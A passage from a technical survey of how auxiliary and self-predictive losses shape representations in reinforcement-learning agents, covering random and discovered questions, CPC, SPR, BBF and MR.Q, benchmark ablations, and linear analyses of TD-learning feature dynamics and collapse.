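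Adding any one of the three tasks to A3C improved its performance in Labyrinth, and combining them helped further. Another experiment, on three maze levels, compared adding pixel control to A3C with adding one of two simpler pixel-based tasks, reconstructing the input image or predicting the next change in the pixels. Pixel control gave the best results, followed by predicting the change. Reconstruction sped up learning at first but led to worse final scores than plain A3C. Jaderberg and colleagues retuned the settings for every method on every level, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain these differences.

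They suspect that reconstruction puts too much weight on irrelevant parts of the image, since the objects that give reward are rarely in view. They argue for control with the example of a baby that tries to see as much red as possible. The baby has to learn to pull red objects closer, move towards them or cry until its parents bring one. Reconstructing the red in an image doesn't require these skills, which are useful for many other goals.

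This is plausible, but pixel control differs from predicting the next change in two ways. It covers many future steps, and it depends on which actions the agent takes. The experiment varied both at once, so it can't show which of them helped.

### Questions generated at random

Zheng and colleagues varied the two separately, using questions that nobody had designed. Their generator builds a question network of the kind that Sutton and Tanner used in TD networks, where one prediction can be the target of another. For Atari it works as follows:

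1. It divides each frame into 16 patches and applies the same random linear function to each patch. The cumulants are the absolute changes in these 16 outputs from one frame to the next.
2. It creates 16 base predictions, one for the discounted sum of each cumulant under the agent's current policy, with γ = 0.95.
3. For each action in the game, it creates 16 further predictions, which assume that the agent takes that action now. The target of each is a randomly chosen cumulant at the next step plus the next value of a randomly chosen prediction from the layer below.
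4. It repeats step 3 until there are eight such layers.

In a game with 18 actions, this gives 16 + 8 × 16 × 18 = 2,320 predictions. One of them might be the sum of the change in patch 7 if the agent moves left now, the change in patch 3 if it fires on the next step, and the discounted changes in patch 5 after that. If the agent moves left and patch 7 changes by 0.3, and the prediction for the rest is then 1.1, then the target is 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4. If the agent takes any other action, this prediction gets no update on that step.

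An experiment in an empty room of 7 × 7 squares illustrates why depth and actions matter. The agent moved at random and had to estimate the value of each square, given a reward at one square in the top row. The only cumulant, touch, was 1 when a wall blocked the agent's move and 0 otherwise. Only the touch predictions trained the shared layers. The value estimates were poor when those layers were trained to predict the discounted sum of touches under the random policy, and also when they were left untrained. The room is symmetrical, so squares in matching positions on opposite sides have the same sum, even if one is much closer to the reward.

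Predictions about particular actions break this symmetry. If the agent tries to go left three times, it touches the wall three times from the first column, twice from the second, once from the third and never from the fourth. Going right distinguishes the other columns in the same way, and going up and down distinguishes the rows. Three-step predictions therefore require the network to tell all 49 squares apart. With these predictions, the value error fell to zero, as it did for a network trained directly on the reward. Random questions about 64 random cumulants eventually did as well as the touch predictions.

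One-step predictions scored worst in all six Atari games. Scores were also consistently lower when Zheng and colleagues removed the conditions on actions but kept the rest of the question network. But the full random questions beat simple discounted sums in only three of the six games, roughly tied in two and lost in one, although the version with discounted sums had many more cumulants. Predicting several steps ahead clearly helped, while the benefit of conditioning on actions depended more on the game and on what it was compared with.

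The main comparison covered 49 Atari games and 12 tasks in DeepMind Lab, the public successor to Labyrinth. The base agent was A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel copies update in step. On Atari, random questions matched or clearly beat three designed tasks: pixel control, value prediction at ten different discounts, and CURL, which trains the network to match different crops of the same frames. On DeepMind Lab, they clearly beat pixel control and the extra value predictions. (Zheng and colleagues left CURL out there because it isn't designed for tasks that need long memory.)

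This result suggests that a useful question need not be about something recognisable, such as an object or a reward. The generator randomly selects which image patches and action sequences each question concerns, but the rest is designed. It divides the image into patches and uses absolute change as its signal, much as pixel control does, and Zheng and colleagues chose the depth and number of questions.

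### Keeping reward gradients out of the shared layers

Zheng and colleagues then put a stop-gradient in front of the policy and value heads, so that only the random questions trained the shared layers. On Atari, this agent outscored an ordinary A2C agent, whose reward gradients trained the whole network. On DeepMind Lab, it matched A2C's final performance. Agents trained on the designed tasks with the same stop-gradient did not outscore A2C on Atari.

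Extra predictions can therefore be enough to train features that support good control, at least in these games. Reward still trained the policy and value heads, which in the Atari agent included a hidden layer of 512 units, so the agent could build some task-specific features there. Reward also changed the data, because an agent that plays better reaches new parts of the game, and it changed what the base predictions were about, because they depended on the agent's current policy.

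A network with no hidden layer after the stop-gradient would be a stricter test. Farebrother and colleagues (2023) come close to this in *Proto-Value Networks*. They trained a large network on many automatically generated tasks, then trained an agent to play Atari using only a linear function of the network's features. The agent reached scores comparable to those of established agents after about 4 million interactions with the reward. A random convolutional network also carries some useful information, and Zheng and colleagues included an untrained network only in the room experiment. But the architecture can't explain all of their Atari result, since agents trained on one-step questions did worse with the same network.

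A2C's scores show that reward can also train usable features. Either signal can train them without the other's gradients, so when both train the same layers, the score can't show which one produced a particular feature.

### Automatic choice of questions

Questions can be generated at random or learned instead of designed by hand. In the earlier paper *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to produce them. This question network receives the next few observations and outputs cumulants and discounts. The main network receives only past observations and learns to predict the answers under its current policy. The agent needs the question network only during training, which can wait until the future observations arrive.

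To improve the questions, the method runs several ordinary training steps and adds up the reward loss along the way. It then works out how that total would change with each weight of the question network:

η ← η − α∇_η Σₖ L_RL(θₖ)

Here η stands for the question network's weights and θₖ for the main network's weights after k training steps. The update favours questions whose answers make the main task easier to learn. In a small grid world, looking only one or two steps ahead produced useless features. Performance generally improved with more steps, though 50 did worse than 25. Most of the experiments used ten.

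Veeriah and colleagues also stopped the reward gradients from reaching the shared layers. With discovered questions, the agent learned optimal policies in two grid worlds. On Atari, it learned more slowly than IMPALA, a strong agent trained on reward, but reached comparable scores. Pixel control and reward prediction led to almost no learning on Atari in the same test. Pixel control may therefore work much better as a supplement to reward, as in UNREAL, than as a replacement for it.

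Reward still influenced the features indirectly here, despite the stop-gradient, because the questions were selected using the reward loss. Random questions remove this influence, so the experiment by Zheng and colleagues is clearer evidence that prediction alone can train useful features.

Training the shared layers on both reward and discovered questions had uneven benefits across games. No auxiliary task beat IMPALA on every one of the 57 Atari games. Even on the ten games where pixel control had helped most, discovered questions brought large gains in six, small gains in two and losses in two.

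Discovered questions are also hard to interpret. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2023) makes this easier by tying each question to an object. A component called slot attention learns to divide the image into objects by reconstructing it, and the reward loss then trains one cumulant for each of five slots. The agent receives the five answers as extra inputs, so here it does use them when it acts.

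In a grid world with coloured goals, the value functions for the red and blue goals were each highest near their own goal. This is direct but informal evidence of what the answers track. When both methods were limited to five questions, the method also adapted better than Veeriah and colleagues' to game levels that changed after every episode. However, it depends on slot attention to find the right objects, and slot attention tends to put objects of similar colour in the same slot.

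Other methods choose auxiliary tasks by trial and selection. *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test* (2022) describes a method that generates candidate tasks and tests their usefulness. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) uses evolutionary search to select losses based on the agent's performance.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) went further and replaced the whole hand-written loss with a neural network. Its agents make additional predictions with no predefined meaning, and the learned loss determines what those predictions come to represent. The resulting method, DiscoRL, outperformed many existing algorithms, including in environments not used to discover it. The predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the policy would soon be. This information concerns the agent's own prospects and behaviour,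 and falls well short of a full account of the environment's dynamics.

*Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) applies Veeriah and colleagues' method to share prices. In a single 15-month test on stocks in the Dow Jones index, the agent's annual return was 21.8%, compared with 15.7% for the same learning algorithm without extra questions. Orra and colleagues suggest that the questions gave the network better representations of the market, but they infer this from the trading results.

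### How a score can rise without new knowledge

Researchers often infer better representations from higher scores, but UNREAL's results show why this is risky. Value replay raised scores on Labyrinth, although it gives the network nothing new to predict and only trains the existing value function further on recent experience. Adding image reconstruction lowered the agent's final scores, even though a network must retain many details of an image to redraw it.

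Echchahed and Castro write that auxiliary tasks can also help by acting as regularisers, which reduce overfitting, or by leading the agent to explore more informative states. Either effect could raise the score even if the network held no more facts about the environment than before.

We can work out what the touch predictions require in the empty room because it has only 49 squares and one cumulant, but nobody can do this for 2,320 random questions about an Atari game. The answers may depend on the ball's position, but the network might also predict them fairly well from something simpler, such as how much activity each part of the screen usually has. Finding out whether the network has learned the ball's position or something simpler requires a probe on its hidden state.

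## Score comparisons for agents that predict future representations: CPC and SPR

UNREAL and the random-question agents predict signals computed from the image. Other auxiliary losses train the network to predict its own representation of later observations. In contrastive predictive coding (CPC), the network picks out the real future from a set of alternatives. In self-predictive representations (SPR), it predicts the future representation directly. The evidence for both is again mainly scores.

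### Contrastive predictive coding

Predicting every detail of the next camera image wastes capacity, according to van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. An image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label that picks out one of 1,024 kinds of object takes only 10. CPC avoids redrawing the image:

1. An encoder turns each observation x_t into a vector z_t.
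2. A recurrent network summarises the vectors so far in a context vector c_t. In an agent, this is the hidden state.
3. For each distance k into the future, a matrix W_k turns c_t into a prediction of z_{t+k}. A candidate observation x with vector z gets the score f_k(x, c_t) = exp(zᵀW_k c_t), which is high when z lines up with the prediction.
4. The network scores N candidates. One, the positive sample, is the observation that really came k steps later. The other N − 1, the negative samples, come from elsewhere in the data.
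5. Training minimises the InfoNCE loss, which is small when the positive sample gets most of the total score:

L_N = −E[log( f_k(x_{t+k}, c_t) / Σⱼ f_k(xⱼ, c_t) )]

Suppose there are four candidates, and zᵀW_k c_t is 2 for the real future and 0 for the other three. The scores are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, so the network gives the real future a probability of 7.39/10.39 = 0.71, and the loss is −log 0.71 = 0.34. If the encoder gave every observation the same vector, all four scores would be equal and the loss would be log 4 = 1.39. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) explains that the negative samples prevent the encoder from minimizing the loss this way. With a squared error and no negatives, identical vectors would give a loss of zero.

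The loss also has a link to mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the ideal score is proportional to p(x_{t+k} | c_t)/p(x_{t+k}), or how much likelier the context makes an observation than it would otherwise be. It follows that

I(x_{t+k}; c_t) ≥ log N − L_N

If the average loss in the example were 0.34, the hidden state would contain at least 1.39 − 0.34 = 1.05 nats of information about the later observation, or about 1.5 bits. With four candidates, the bound cannot exceed 2 bits, so showing that the hidden state contains more than that requires more negatives.

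The bound doesn't show what the information is about. If the negatives come from mazes with different wall colours, the network can pick out the real future by colour alone, without tracking where the agent is. A speech experiment by van den Oord and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. When some of the negatives were other moments from the same recording, a linear probe on c_t identified which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when all the negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, probably because the speaker's voice was often enough to pick out the right answer. It was 64.6% again when they all came from other recordings by the same speaker.

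How far ahead the network predicted mattered even more. Predicting up to 12 steps ahead, or 120 milliseconds, gave the 64.6% accuracy. Predicting only two steps ahead gave 28.5%, barely better than an untrained network. This is presumably because sound changes so little in 20 milliseconds that the network can predict it without recognising anything.

Van den Oord and colleagues added the CPC loss to A2C, the base agent in the random-question experiments, and tested it on five DeepMind Lab tasks. These were a water maze, a search for goals, an arena with objects to seek and avoid, laser tag against three opponents, and a puzzle with keys and doors. The network predicted up to 30 steps ahead. The agents with and without the CPC loss had the same encoder and LSTM, and CPC added only the prediction matrices. After a billion frames, the agent with the CPC loss performed significantly better on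 four of the five tasks.

In laser tag, CPC neither helped nor hurt. Van den Oord and colleagues suspect that the agent can do well in this task without memory, just by reacting to what it sees. That is plausible, since CPC trains the recurrent summary, but they didn't test it. The seek-and-avoid arena doesn't obviously need much memory either, and CPC helped there.

The predictor in this agent doesn't receive the actions that the agent will take. It therefore learns what tends to follow under the current policy (P^π), not the full dynamics. (A later variant, action-conditional CPC, gives the predictor the actions as well.)

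### Self-predictive representations

SPR conditions its predictions on actions and needs no negative samples. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, added it to Rainbow, a Q-learning agent that combines several earlier improvements. At each update, the method takes a short sequence of observations and actions from the replay buffer:

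1. The online encoder, which consists of the agent's own convolutional layers, turns the first observation into a representation z_t.
2. A small convolutional network, the transition model h, predicts the next representation from this one and the action the agent took: ẑ_{t+1} = h(z_t, a_t). It then receives its own output and the next action, and continues in this way for five steps.
3. A target encoder turns the five observations that really followed into target representations. Its weights are a running average of the online encoder's: θ_target ← τθ_target + (1 − τ)θ_online.
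4. Further layers compress the predictions and the targets into shorter vectors, ŷ and ỹ. The predictions also pass through one extra linear layer.
5. The loss is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between them:

L_SPR = −Σₖ (ŷ_{t+k} · ỹ_{t+k}) / (‖ŷ_{t+k}‖ ‖ỹ_{t+k}‖), for k = 1 to 5

Cosine similarity depends only on direction. A prediction of (3, 4) for a target of (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, and so does a prediction of (6, 8). A stop-gradient on the targets means the loss can move the prediction towards the target but not the reverse. The agent minimises L_RL + 2L_SPR, and both terms train the encoder. The agent chooses actions using only its Q-values, not the transition model.

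SPR usually also includes data augmentation. Before encoding each observation, it randomly shifts the image by up to four pixels and varies the brightness. The prediction and its target therefore start from differently altered images, and the network has to ignore these alterations to match the prediction to the target.

Without negatives, a network could predict perfectly by giving every observation the same representation, a failure called collapse. The stop-gradient helps prevent this. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the reward loss also helps, because it trains the encoder to keep states apart.

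### Separating prediction from augmentation

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human tester. In 2020, SPR set a record with a median of 0.415. The previous best was 0.268, from DrQ, an agent that relied on augmentation. The record fell long ago, but the ablations are still informative:

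| Agent | Augmentation | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | no | 0.204 | 0.240 |
| Rainbow | yes | 0.346 | 0.480 |
| SPR, five steps | no | 0.307 | 0.463 |
| SPR, no prediction over time | yes | 0.271 | 0.507 |
| SPR, one step | yes | 0.301 | 0.570 |
| SPR, five steps | yes | 0.415 | 0.704 |

Augmentation alone raised Rainbow's median score by 0.142, more than the 0.103 from prediction alone. Full SPR, which uses both, raised it by 0.211, so adding prediction to Rainbow with augmentation accounted for only 0.069 of that gain. On the mean score, the two contributed about equally, and their combined gain was almost exactly the sum of their separate gains. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games usually determine the median, so small differences in it mean little.

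The version without prediction over time trains the network only to match two altered copies of the same observation. Its median score was below that of Rainbow with augmentation, and its mean score was only slightly higher. Scores improved as the agent predicted further ahead, up to about five steps. These results are good evidence that prediction over time provides a benefit beyond that of augmentation.

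Other factors could also have affected the scores in this test, though. The SPR loss is a sum over future steps, and its weight stayed the same, so predicting five steps also gave the auxiliary loss more influence on the encoder. The version of SPR without augmentation also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and can reduce overfitting by itself.

The details of the loss mattered as much as what it predicted. Removing the stop-gradient lowered full SPR's median from 0.415 to 0.278. Replacing the cosine loss with a squared error gave a median of 0.040, hardly better than random play. Another variant compared the convolutional features directly, without the compression layers. Those layers include the first layer of the Q-learning head, so without them the loss trained only about 80,000 of the network's three to four million weights. This variant's median was 0.171,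 well below that of Rainbow with augmentation and no SPR loss.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tried CPC-style losses in the same agent, with augmentation. Predicting one step ahead gave a median score of 0.231, and predicting five steps ahead with a transition model gave 0.172. Both mean scores were close to augmented Rainbow's. CPC's success in DeepMind Lab didn't carry over, but the conditions were very different. The DeepMind Lab agents had a recurrent memory and trained on a billion frames, while these agents trained on only 400,000 and had no memory beyond four stacked frames. The contrastive versions also reused Rainbow settings chosen for SPR, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

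*Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022) makes a stronger case for augmentation as the main cause. They used evolutionary search to look for the best combination of self-supervised losses, which are losses like these that need no labels. Agents trained with the combination they found didn't meaningfully outperform agents that used only carefully designed augmentation. No single loss or type of augmentation was best in every environment tested, including a real robot.

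Echchahed and Castro put augmentation in a separate class from auxiliary and contrastive losses because it doesn't learn a representation directly. This distinction helps when interpreting results like SPR's. Random shifts train the network to ignore small movements of the image, but they contain no information about what an action will do.

### BBF and larger networks

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a much stronger descendant of SPR. BBF has a larger network, makes eight training updates per step and periodically resets part of its weights. Its interquartile mean score on Atari 100k, the average of the middle half of all runs, was 1.045, compared with 0.337 for SPR.

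When Schwarzer and colleagues removed the self-predictive loss from BBF, its performance fell substantially. They remark that this seems to contradict the findings of Li, Shang and colleagues. But the two results are compatible, because a loss can improve one agent without outperforming good augmentation in others. The BBF experiment removed a loss and left the rest of the agent unchanged, while the evolutionary search compared the best losses with the best augmentation.

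The loss also accounts for only part of BBF's progress. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks BBF's components by importance and puts the self-predictive loss sixth, after the larger network, more frequent updates, resets, the way the agent adds up rewards over several steps, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

Scores have continued to rise for reasons unrelated to prediction. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates. With two updates per step, the ensemble's interquartile mean score was 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF network and 0.72 for one network about as large as all five combined. Each of the five networks had its own self-predictive loss, but Feigenbaum and colleagues didn't test the agent without these losses.

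### MR.Q: features trained only by prediction

In SPR and BBF, the reward loss and the predictive loss both train the encoder. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, MR.Q, whose encoder is instead trained to predict the next reward, the next representation and whether the episode will end. The policy and value networks learn from the encoder's output, but their gradients don't reach the encoder, so reward shapes the features only through the reward prediction.

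A short calculation shows why such features should be good for estimating values. Let z be a vector that represents the current state and action. Suppose that a linear function of z gives the expected reward, zᵀw, and another gives the expected next vector, zᵀW. The expected reward one step later is then zᵀWw, the one after that is zᵀW²w, and so on. Adding them up with the usual discount gives

Q = zᵀ(w + γWw + γ²W²w + …)

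The value is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the features, so the agent can compute it without simulating the future. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the two predictions are slightly wrong, the error in the value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a weighted sum of the predictions' worst errors. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 100.

In the calculation, the next vector depends on the next action, so it changes whenever the policy does. MR.Q removes this dependence by predicting a representation of the next state alone. The exact linear relationship then no longer holds, so MR.Q estimates values with a non-linear network.

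Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q in 118 environments with a single group of settings. They then removed the predictive losses and trained the encoder through the value function instead. Scores fell in all four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Scale | Change without the predictive losses |
|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion | 1 = score of TD3, a standard control algorithm | −0.56 |
| DeepMind Control, joint positions and speeds as input | 1 = maximum reward | −0.19 |
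| DeepMind Control, images as input | 1 = maximum reward | −0.07 |
| Atari | 1 = human score | −0.78 |

This is a direct comparison with and without prediction, but it removes all three losses at once, so it can't show how much of the difference came from learning the dynamics. Other ablations suggest that reward prediction was very important on Atari. Just changing the reward loss to a squared error lowered the Atari score by 0.79, as much as removing all three losses. Predicting one step ahead instead of several lowered the Atari score by 0.33 but slightly improved the Gym scores.

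### Comparisons with planning agents

Agents like these suggest that a learned model has important uses besides planning. On Atari 100k, BBF had an interquartile mean of 1.045, about the same as the 1.020 of EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero that plans by tree search. EfficientZero had the higher median (1.116 against 0.917), but its results came from only three runs per game. Neither agent clearly scored better, and BBF needed much less computation.

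MR.Q had the best scores on both groups of DeepMind Control tasks, ahead of the planning agent TD-MPC2. On Atari it scored lower than DreamerV3, which learns a policy from trajectories that its model generates. However, DreamerV3's model had 40 times as many parameters. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that planning may reliably help only in more complex settings, such as Go.

The largest comparison so far covers 200 tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one MR.Q agent on all of them and compared it with Newt, a recent planning agent built on TD-MPC2. After two million steps, MR.Q had a normalised score of 0.11 and Newt had 0.08. When training ended at ten million steps, their scores were similar. MR.Q also adapted better to 28 new tasks,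 reaching 0.62 after 200,000 steps of further training on each, compared with 0.55 for Newt.

Model-free agents with predictive losses can therefore match or beat strong planning agents on many control tasks, usually with less computation, which shows that an agent may not need to plan. How much the predictive loss contributed is unclear, because the planning agents EfficientZero and Newt also train their networks to predict future representations.

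Obando-Ceron and colleagues made two more direct comparisons. In the first, they added predictive losses like MR.Q's to PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, and tested it on two simulated bodies that learn to move. PPO with these losses did better than standard PPO at all four network sizes, and standard PPO gained little or nothing from a larger network.

In the second, they compared MR.Q with TD3, the algorithm it extends, on four groups of tasks. MR.Q did better on three and about the same on the fourth. But this TD3 agent had no encoder and worked directly from the raw state and a description of the task, so the two agents differed in architecture as well as loss. The TD3 agent, which used neither prediction nor planning, also matched or beat Newt on all four groups, so MR.Q's lead over Newt is weak evidence for predictive losses.

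### Other reasons for higher scores

Another rival explanation, besides augmentation, is that predictive losses may protect the network from partial collapse, in which its features come to vary in only a few directions. Obando-Ceron and colleagues counted how many directions were needed to capture 95% of the variation in the features. On two groups of tasks, MR.Q needed 89 and 66 directions, compared with 21 and 15 for the agent without an encoder. MR.Q also had fewer inactive units, especially in its value network.

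Either difference could help the agent learn, since inactive units waste capacity and similar features make states harder to tell apart. Neither implies that the network encodes more information about the dynamics. A network with random weights can also have features that vary in many directions. Because the comparison removed the whole encoder, the predictive loss may not explain all of the difference.

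A third possibility is that predictive losses help by providing more frequent gradients than rare rewards do, and more stable ones than value targets, which shift as the policy improves. But what the network predicts evidently matters too. Matching two copies of the same frame gave SPR's encoder a gradient at every update but improved its scores little. One-step random questions also gave frequent gradients, yet they did worst in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. Predicting several steps ahead usually works better.

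These agents therefore probably learn something useful about how their environments change. How much they learn is harder to infer, because SPR's targets come from the network itself. If the encoder doesn't represent the ball's position, the network can still predict its own future representations perfectly. Only another loss, such as the one from reward, would then require the encoder to represent that position.

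## Mathematical analysis of what each loss writes into a representation

In simplified settings, mathematical analysis can show what a loss writes into a hidden state, something scores can't show. It can establish which situations an encoder must distinguish once the loss reaches its minimum and, for linear models, how the features change during training.

### What each loss requires

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, sort representations by what one could compute from them. An encoder turns the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, into a representation z. They define three levels:

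- At the value level, two histories may share a representation only if every action has the same optimal value after both.
- At the self-predictive level, z and the next action are enough to work out the expected reward and the probabilities of the next representation.
- At the observation-predictive level, z and the next action are enough to work out the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation. The encoder must also be able to update z using only its old value, the action and the new observation.

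Ni and colleagues prove that every observation-predictive representation is self-predictive, and that every self-predictive representation meets the value condition. Neither implication holds in reverse.

A small example shows what information can be lost. A robot has a single action, "go on". Room A gives no reward and leads to room B. Room B gives a reward of 1 and room C gives 0.9, and both lead to the exit, where the robot stays and receives no further reward. Wherever the robot is, it can see a lamp that alternates between red and green. With γ = 0.9, the values are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for room A, 1 for room B, 0.9 for room C and 0 for the exit.

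| Level | What the encoder must keep apart | Fewest distinct representations |
|---|---|---|
| Value | B, the exit, and A or C | 3 |
| Self-predictive | A, B, C and the exit | 4 |
| Observation-predictive | each place with each lamp colour | 8 |

At the value level, A and C can share a representation, which then can't be used to predict whether the robot will go to B or to the exit. A self-predictive encoder has to separate A and C, but it can ignore the lamp. Only the observation-predictive encoder must also track the lamp.

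These are minimum requirements, so an encoder trained only on values may keep far more information than it needs, as even random networks do. The requirements also do not specify where the network stores the rule that connects one state to the next. The hidden state may hold just the lamp's present colour, while the weights of the prediction head hold the fact that the colour alternates.

SPR has no head that predicts reward, so it may seem to fall short of the self-predictive level. Ni and colleagues show that it doesn't have to. If z gives the correct optimal values Q and also predicts the next representation z′, then the expected reward follows:

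r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γE[max Q(z′, a′)]

If A and C in the example shared a representation, self-prediction would require the states that follow them, B and the exit, to share one too. But B and the exit have different values, 1 and 0, so value prediction requires them to have different representations. Training on both losses therefore gives A and C different representations, at least if both losses reach their minimum.

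Randomness weakens this guarantee. A self-prediction loss with a squared error determines only the average of the next representation. If that representation is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0, just as it would be if the representation were always 0. The loss is guaranteed to capture the full distribution only in a deterministic environment.

### How value estimates pick up dynamics

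The value level describes the encoder after training. During training, the agent can learn the value of C from C's own reward, but its estimate for A can't rise until its estimate for B has. The estimates for A and C therefore differ for a while, even though their final values are the same, and a network that fits these estimates has to represent the two rooms differently.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, studied these intermediate stages. They write the value estimates as V = Φw, where Φ has one row of features for each state and w contains the weights of the value head. Temporal-difference learning then changes both:

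dΦ/dt = α(R + γP^πΦw − Φw)wᵀ

dw/dt = βΦᵀ(R + γP^πΦw − Φw)

The expression in brackets is the average temporal-difference error in each state. R is the expected reward, and α and β are learning rates. Because the error contains the matrix P^π, the transition probabilities under the current policy affect how the features are updated, even though the agent trains only on reward.

This simplified model has a finite number of states and a fixed policy, and it updates every state equally. Each state also has its own row of features, so unlike in a deep network, learning about one state can't change the features of another through shared weights.

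Even so, the two equations together are hard to solve. They become simple if the agent keeps a table of values instead of learning features:

dV/dt = R − (I − γP^π)V

Here I is the identity matrix. The solution depends on the eigenvectors of P^π, which the matrix only rescales, and on their eigenvalues λ, the scaling factors. The error in V shrinks along each eigenvector separately, at the rate 1 − γλ.

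A two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1 has a transition matrix with eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the two rates are 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.10 and 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Lyle and Rowland assume that the transition matrix has a full set of real eigenvectors and that its eigenvalues all differ in absolute value, with 1 as the largest. The chain meets these conditions, so their result applies to its table of values.

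Suppose there is no reward and the initial estimates for the two states are 1 and 0, which can be written as 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1). After 10 units of time, the first coefficient has shrunk to 0.5 × e⁻¹ = 0.184 and the second to 0.5 × e⁻²·⁸ = 0.030, so the estimates are 0.214 and 0.154. The average has fallen to 37% of its initial value, and the gap between the states to 6%.

The part that lasts longest is therefore the same in both states. This is true in general, because each row of P^π sums to 1, which makes a constant vector an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The next eigenvectors do distinguish states, typically by separating regions that the agent seldom moves between, such as two rooms joined by a narrow door. Lyle and Rowland show that if an agent learns K value estimates from different starting points, their errors come to lie in the space spanned by the top K eigenvectors.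 The estimates then contain information about slow transitions even if the agent never receives any reward.

Monte Carlo learning, which trains each estimate on complete returns, reaches the same final values without this effect. All its errors shrink at the same rate, so the estimates move in a straight line from their initial values to the true ones. The extra information comes from updating each estimate towards the next state's estimate, and it fades as the estimates converge. This is one reason to expect some trace of the dynamics in a reward-only agent that uses temporal-difference learning, though only of P^π.

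### Sparse rewards and random cumulants

The rates of 0.10 and 0.28 apply to a table of values. Lyle and Rowland carry them over to features only in a limiting case, where a very large number of value heads share the features and each head has random weights that never change. Without reward, the features then follow the same law as the table:

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP^π)Φ

A single head with trainable weights behaves differently. If the chain has one feature and no reward, the feature's update contains the factor w², so with α = 1 the two rates are 0.10w² and 0.28w². If w falls to 0.1, they drop to 0.001 and 0.0028. An agent that has not yet found any reward can predict zero by making w small, which almost stops its features from learning.

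Using many fixed heads avoids this problem but creates another. Without reward, the features align with the top eigenvectors while shrinking towards zero. With reward, in one version of the limit, every feature becomes a multiple of the value function. For the chain with a reward of 1 in the first state, the values are 6.79 and 3.21, so the features can still distinguish the two states. But in a larger environment, all states with the same value would have the same features.

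Random cumulants prevent the collapse. If each head predicts a different random signal, the features converge to

Φ = (I − γP^π)⁻¹Z

where Z is a random matrix. In the chain, this multiplies the part of Z along (1, 1) by 1/0.10 = 10 and the part along (1, −1) by 1/0.28 = 3.57. The difference between the states survives with no reward at all. This agrees with the finding by Zheng and colleagues that random questions can train useful features when a stop-gradient blocks the reward.

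Extra predictions don't have this benefit if the heads all predict the same reward with different discounts. The features then develop as if there were only one discount, the average of them all. The same happens if the heads predict the reward under different policies. Lyle and Rowland found that the tasks contribute separate information if the heads for each task start in their own orthogonal subspace of the feature space.

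They tested the theory by adding random cumulants to Double DQN, a standard Q-learning agent, on Atari. As predicted, these agents generally did well when rewards were sparse, particularly on Montezuma's Revenge. Unexpectedly, scores also rose in games with frequent rewards. Training on Seaquest was unstable.

The assumption of fixed head weights matters. When Lyle and Rowland also trained the weights in a small four-room environment, one feature soon came to resemble a smooth eigenvector, as the theory predicts, but later settled on a jagged one with the most negative eigenvalue. Tang and Munos dropped the assumption in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) and analysed features and weights that are learned together.

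### How self-prediction avoids collapse

Self-prediction alone can collapse, because a constant representation is perfectly predictable. Its targets come entirely from the network, whereas value targets include rewards, which rule out a constant prediction unless the values really are constant.

The two-state chain shows how a stop-gradient helps. Suppose the encoder has one feature, which is +1 in the first state and −1 in the second. The best linear predictor multiplies the current feature by 0.8. It is off by 0.2 when the chain stays in the same state and by 1.8 when it switches, so the mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. Halving the feature to ±0.5 would reduce the error to 0.09 without making the predictions more informative.

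When gradients flow through both the prediction and the target, training shrinks the feature towards zero. A stop-gradient on the target prevents this. The predictions are already right on average in each state, so the average gradient on the feature is zero and the feature keeps its size.

The predictor also has to learn quickly. Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, describe a linear model in which a matrix F predicts the next features from the current ones. If F is always the best predictor for the current features, then

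F = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀP^πΦ

dΦ/dt = (I − Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ)P^πΦFᵀ

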